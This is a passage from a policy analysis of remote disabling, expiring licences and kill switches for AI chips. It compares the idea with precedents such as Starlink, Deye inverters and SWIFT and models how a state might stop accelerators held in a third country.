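| Starlink around Kherson, 2022 | SpaceX | Musk | Avoid escalation | Unknown | Appeals to the Pentagon | Unknown | Reported |
| Parts for Russia's airliners, 2022 | Boeing and Airbus | US and EU | Punish the invasion | Months to years | Stripped jets, smuggled parts | Lessors, passengers | Admitted |
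| Deye inverters, 2024 | Deye | Deye | Probably protect sales rights | Days at most | Unlock codes, replacements | Households in several countries | Admitted, motive disputed |
| US aid and data for Ukraine, 2025 | US government | US president | Force peace talks | Hours for data | Agreed to a ceasefire proposal | None established | Admitted |
| Chip design software, 2025 | Three vendors | US Commerce Department | Bargaining | Days | China bargained with rare earths | Possibly foreign firms in China | Admitted |
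| Nayara's email, 2025 | Microsoft | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | Avoid breaching sanctions | Within ten days | Indian provider, lawsuit | None lasting | Reported |
| Russian Starlink terminals, 2026 | SpaceX, with Kyiv's list | Ukraine's government | Stop enemy use | Two to three days | Radios, cables, other satellites, fraud | Some Ukrainian users | Admitted |
| Starshield speed limit, 2026 | SpaceX | Reportedly the White House | Apparently to stop refinery strikes | One night | Talks, with partial relief | Civilians exposed to drones | Reported |
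| EUV machines in Taiwan | ASML | Nobody yet | Deny them to an invader | Untested | Untested | Would hit world chip supply | Reported |

Once cut off, products that needed the operator's network or the vendor's permission stopped working within minutes or days, while airliners kept flying for years without official parts. But the decision to act often took longer than the action itself. SpaceX took only days to introduce its whitelist, but did so about two years after evidence emerged that Russian forces were using its terminals.

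Bystanders suffered mostly when the party in control had poor records of who owned the equipment. Deye cut off households that had bought its inverters without knowing about territorial limits on their sale, and the Starlink whitelist cut off Ukrainians who had not registered in time.

Companies and governments were also more willing to admit cutting off thieves and enemies than friends. Reports of both restrictions on Ukraine's own Starlink service rely on anonymous sources, although Washington did announce its 2025 pause in aid. The public record therefore probably understates how often suppliers restrict friendly customers.

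### How AI chips differ

| Feature | Starlink terminal | Farm machine | F-35 | Solar inverter | AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a live connection | Always | No | Not for weeks | No | No |
| Depends on updates | Heavily | For some repairs | Heavily | Little | Moderately |
| Where the units are | Scattered | Scattered | A few bases | Millions of homes | Mostly large data centres |
| Users | Civilian and military | Civilian | Military | Civilian | Civilian and military |
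| Rival suppliers | Hardly any | Many | A few | Many, mostly Chinese | A few, mostly American |
| Likely target | An army | Thieves | An air force | Households | Cloud companies, states |

The lack of a live connection matters most. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* points out that many data centres sit behind firewalls, have patchy internet access or deliberately have none. Large cloud companies also rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that sends no signal may be idle.

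Withholding support would also be a weak weapon. A chip keeps running on old software, though its owner misses security fixes and may struggle to run the newest models. Hardware faults would not quickly reduce the number of working chips either. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, faulty GPUs interrupted training 148 times in 54 days, equivalent to about 6% of the chips a year. Even if every such fault permanently disabled a chip, a data centre that started with 10,000 chips and replaced none would still have about 8,300 after three years, though by then they would be slow compared with newer chips.

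Concentration makes AI chips easier to control than most earlier products. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. An inspector can count 10,000 chips in one building far more easily than 10,000 inverters on 10,000 roofs. But Barnett also notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run. If a lock disabled 99% of 10,000 stolen chips, the remaining 100 would be too few to train such a model but enough to run copies of one.

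*Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) stresses that location data does not show who is using a chip. Shutting down the chip would also stop everyone else's work on the same system. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls a full shutdown too drastic for that reason and proposes hardware that can slow a chip gradually.

SpaceX's speed limit is the closest precedent for slowing a device instead of stopping it. The limit spared bystanders at first, but the later dispute over Ukraine's Starshield service showed that a slowdown is easier to deny than a complete outage.

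A buyer who distrusts Nvidia has few alternatives. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites estimates that the company has 70% to 95% of the market for AI chip design. Its largest rivals outside China, such as AMD and Google, are also American, so switching to them would leave the buyer under the same government's authority.

The least encouraging difference from earlier equipment is the target's skill. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) designs his circuits mainly to withstand a secret private project with perhaps $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. He treats an attack by a state as the more ambitious case. People with far fewer resources than such a project defeated Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining.

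### Stopping 10,000 accelerators in a third country

Suppose an exporting state wants to stop 10,000 AI chips in a foreign data centre. The state has legal power over the vendor, the vendor can identify each chip, the operator refuses to cooperate, and the local government will not seize the chips. The stop command and the licence in this example are hypothetical.

| Control | Running after 1 day | 15 days | 30 days | 45 days | 60 days |
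|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry only | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Online stop command, 7,000 chips connected | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 30-day licence, no spares | 9,667 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30-day licence, one spare per chip | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

If the chips only send telemetry, the exporting state cannot shut them down remotely. It may learn within a day that they have moved or stopped reporting. Location data narrows the search to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The state can press the local government to act or tell the vendor to refuse new chips and support, while the operator can delete the monitoring software and keep using the chips. How long these measures take to work depends on diplomacy,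 and the chips may wear out first.

An online stop command is the fastest option, but it reaches only connected chips. Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips, with 7,000 online and the rest on an isolated network. Going by the KA-SAT attack, the command could shut down the 7,000 within an hour or so, but the other 3,000 would never receive it. With a few days' warning, the operator could isolate all 10,000, and after one such shutdown other operators would isolate theirs. A company that rents out chips over the internet cannot disconnect completely, but it can block traffic between its chips and the vendor.

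Petrie proposes permissions that expire because a stop command cannot reliably reach hidden, offline chips.

Under a 30-day renewable licence, the state simply tells the licensing authority to stop renewing. If the expiry dates are spread evenly, about 333 chips stop each day:

chips still running after *t* days = 10,000 × (1 − *t* ÷ 30)

The operator gets another 150,000 chip-days of work, equal to 15 days with every chip running. If all the licences expired on the same date, the data centre would stop all at once, between 1 and 30 days later.

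Disconnecting the chips does not help the operator here. Under the firmware design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), even the owner of an isolated data centre has to apply for licences, which can be done by emailing the chips' identity numbers to a regulator. Hoarding licences is a better defence. If the operator has saved one unused licence for each chip, every chip keeps running for the first 30 days and the operator gets 450,000 chip-days. To prevent this, the regulator could demand signed proof that a chip has used up its old licence before issuing another.

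The design measures a licence in clock cycles instead of days. Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. A 30-day licence would need about 4.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. An operator could make the licence last longer by running the chip more slowly, but would get no extra work out of it. Switching the chip off forfeits the rest of the current licence. In Petrie's later circuit design, the allowance also starts at zero whenever the power comes on, so a power cut could stop the data centre well before the 30 days were up.

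An expired licence could slow a chip rather than stop it completely. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND under which unlicensed GPUs would run at 1% of their normal performance, so the 10,000 accelerators would do the work of 100.

The operator could still apply under a false name, sue, bargain or try to break the hardware lock. Applying under a false name takes the least engineering, and Russian forces tried this after the Starlink whitelist.

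A licence gives the operator's other customers up to a month to move their work, which is less abrupt than the cut-off Nayara complained of. It could also stop chips by accident, just as O2's network failed when Ericsson let a certificate expire. If lawful owners renewed on the last possible day, a three-day failure at the licensing authority would stop one in ten chips. Longer licences reduce that risk but give a hostile operator more time.

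### Would finer controls allow more exports and safer agreements?

Supporters of remote disabling and geofencing start from the danger of losing track of chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A chip would disable itself if it left its permitted area or failed to renew its authorisation. They aim to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, without expecting perfect security, and would keep ordinary export controls in place.

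Others see a benefit for trade. Petrie suggests that licensing might let companies sell to customers whom export controls now exclude. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) argues more narrowly that if the United States could find and deactivate chips smuggled through a third country, it would have less reason to restrict sales to that country. The paper concedes that the United States might need extremely high confidence in the technology before relaxing existing controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise describes hardware controls as a more sophisticated tool than a blunt embargo.

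Some earlier cases support this. If the Wall Street Journal's report is right, altering the HIMARS launchers helped Washington send them to Ukraine while it still feared long-range strikes. The Starlink whitelist let SpaceX cut off Russian troops while still serving Ukrainians nearby. But in both cases the supplier already wanted to serve the customer. None of the cases shows a government lifting an existing ban because it had gained the ability to disable the equipment remotely.

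A more precise control also does not oblige the exporting state to keep its side of the bargain. The United States restricted the H20 even though Nvidia had designed it to comply with American limits. A country that accepted lockable chips in return for access would be relying on the same kind of promise, and the exporting state could also disable the chips that country already owned.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how rival states could make agreements safer by fitting AI chips with FlexHEG guarantee processors. Each state could then prove that it was respecting agreed limits on AI development without revealing its secrets. In a stricter version, the chips would block any computation that broke the rules.

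One argument that such an agreement could last uses a simple model of two rivals. Suppose each side values winning an AI race at 1.5 times the current balance of power, and the side that breaks the agreement first has a 75% chance of winning. If the race also carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and both defeat and catastrophe count as zero, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, while keeping it is worth 1. Treating catastrophe as even modestly worse than defeat therefore makes keeping the agreement the better choice.

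The model leaves out governments using their control over a supplier to win an unrelated dispute, which stands out in the earlier cases. Washington held back chip design software to get rare earths, and reportedly slowed Starshield to protect Russian refineries. A state that expected such treatment might refuse to join no matter how much it feared a catastrophe.

Aarne and Petrie themselves think that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips. With verification, one side could respond at once if the other stopped proving compliance, whereas with chip enforcement, one side could secretly break the locks on its own chips while its rival's stayed locked. Their argument supports mutual inspection more than remote disabling. So does the Nunn–Lugar programme, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent. The United States helped secure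 former Soviet weapons materials under the programme, but neither country gained a way to switch off the other's weapons.

### Coercion, lost trust and new points of attack

Critics focus on who would control the switch. Kellerman calls tracking and remote disabling "an enormous transfer of power to one actor: America", and expects that in wartime Washington could order companies to disable chips. He doubts that rivals would accept this as a shared safety measure. The precedents mostly support his view. Within two years the United States used engines and design software to put pressure on China, and intelligence and apparently satellite speed limits to put pressure on Ukraine.

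It did all of this without a kill switch, so refusing to build one would not end the coercion. A switch would extend American leverage beyond future deliveries to chips customers already own. Kellerman adds that this leverage would fade if China built competitive chips of its own. The cases also support this, since buyers left most readily when they had a good substitute.

Nvidia objects to kill switches on grounds of security and trust. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares building one into a chip to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip promoted by the US National Security Agency in 1993 that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and according to CSIS, European and Asian companies used the episode to sell alternatives.

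Nvidia has a commercial reason to resist, because it would have to disable its own customers' chips, but its security argument is still sound. The KA-SAT attacker needed only one management network to disable modems across Europe, and a licensing authority would be at least as tempting a target. In Petrie's designs, a thief who stole the signing keys could license any chip, and a saboteur who destroyed every copy of the keys could permanently disable every chip. Keeping more copies reduces the risk of sabotage but makes theft more likely.

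But the KA-SAT attack needed no kill switch, so the added risk depends on how well Nvidia already protects its chips' updates.

The evidence on whether lost trust drives buyers away is mixed. Beijing used its suspicions about the H20 to discourage purchases, and CSIS warns that other buyers could turn to suppliers they consider more neutral. But most F-35 customers kept their orders despite similar fears, because replacing the jet would have been slow and expensive. For now, cloud companies outside China would have much the same difficulty replacing Nvidia's chips. Still, a kill switch that Nvidia openly built would give them more reason to leave than a rumour has given F-35 customers.

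### Sharing authority over the switch

Several proposals try to prevent misuse by giving more than one party a say, but their effects depend on whether every party must approve or only one. Petrie's 2024 design could require several regulators to sign each licence. That makes forgery harder, but if every signature is necessary, any one regulator can stop a chip by refusing. Aarne and Petrie suggest instead that a licence from any one of several major states should be enough, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused.

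Suppose three states each hold a key. Each state has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a licence and a 1% chance of having its key stolen, independently of the others.

| Rule for a valid licence | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance that thieves can issue licences |
|---|---|---|
| All three states sign | 27.1% | 0.0001% |
| Any two sign | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Any one signs | 0.1% | 3.0% |

Requiring signatures from two of three states looks like a sensible compromise if the states are independent, but three close allies under pressure from the same government might all refuse together. Which states hold the keys is just as important. If China could license chips by itself, the United States could not use the system to disable chips smuggled to China. But if China had no key, shared authority would protect America's allies while giving Beijing little reassurance.

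Aarne and Petrie also propose two limits on the holders of the switch that would make selective punishment harder. The chips could always allow small amounts of computing. A region lock could check only whether a chip was near an approved server, so its operators could exclude a place but not single out a customer within it. Ansari rates control by several parties as "speculative" because nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens when a signatory does not respond.

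None of the earlier equipment cases had a formal rule requiring an independent party's agreement before a device stopped. The Starlink whitelist came closest, because SpaceX needed Kyiv's list. But Kyiv had no veto, and SpaceX could change the speed limit without Kyiv's agreement. Nayara's lawsuit worked as a check only after the cut-off.

The payment network SWIFT is a better precedent, although it is a service and not a device. The United States and Europe share influence over it, but in November 2018 it suspended several Iranian banks under pressure from the United States, the stronger partner, which had renewed its sanctions on Iran. European governments opposed the sanctions.

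A chip could be designed to resist such pressure better than a company can, but only if its maker cannot change the rule later. In Petrie's firmware design, the vendor's key can approve new firmware, so a government that controlled the vendor could order an update that bypassed the other signatories. His later design fixes the licensing authorities' public keys in the circuits, where an update cannot replace them. Foreign governments would still have to check that the factory had built those circuits as promised.
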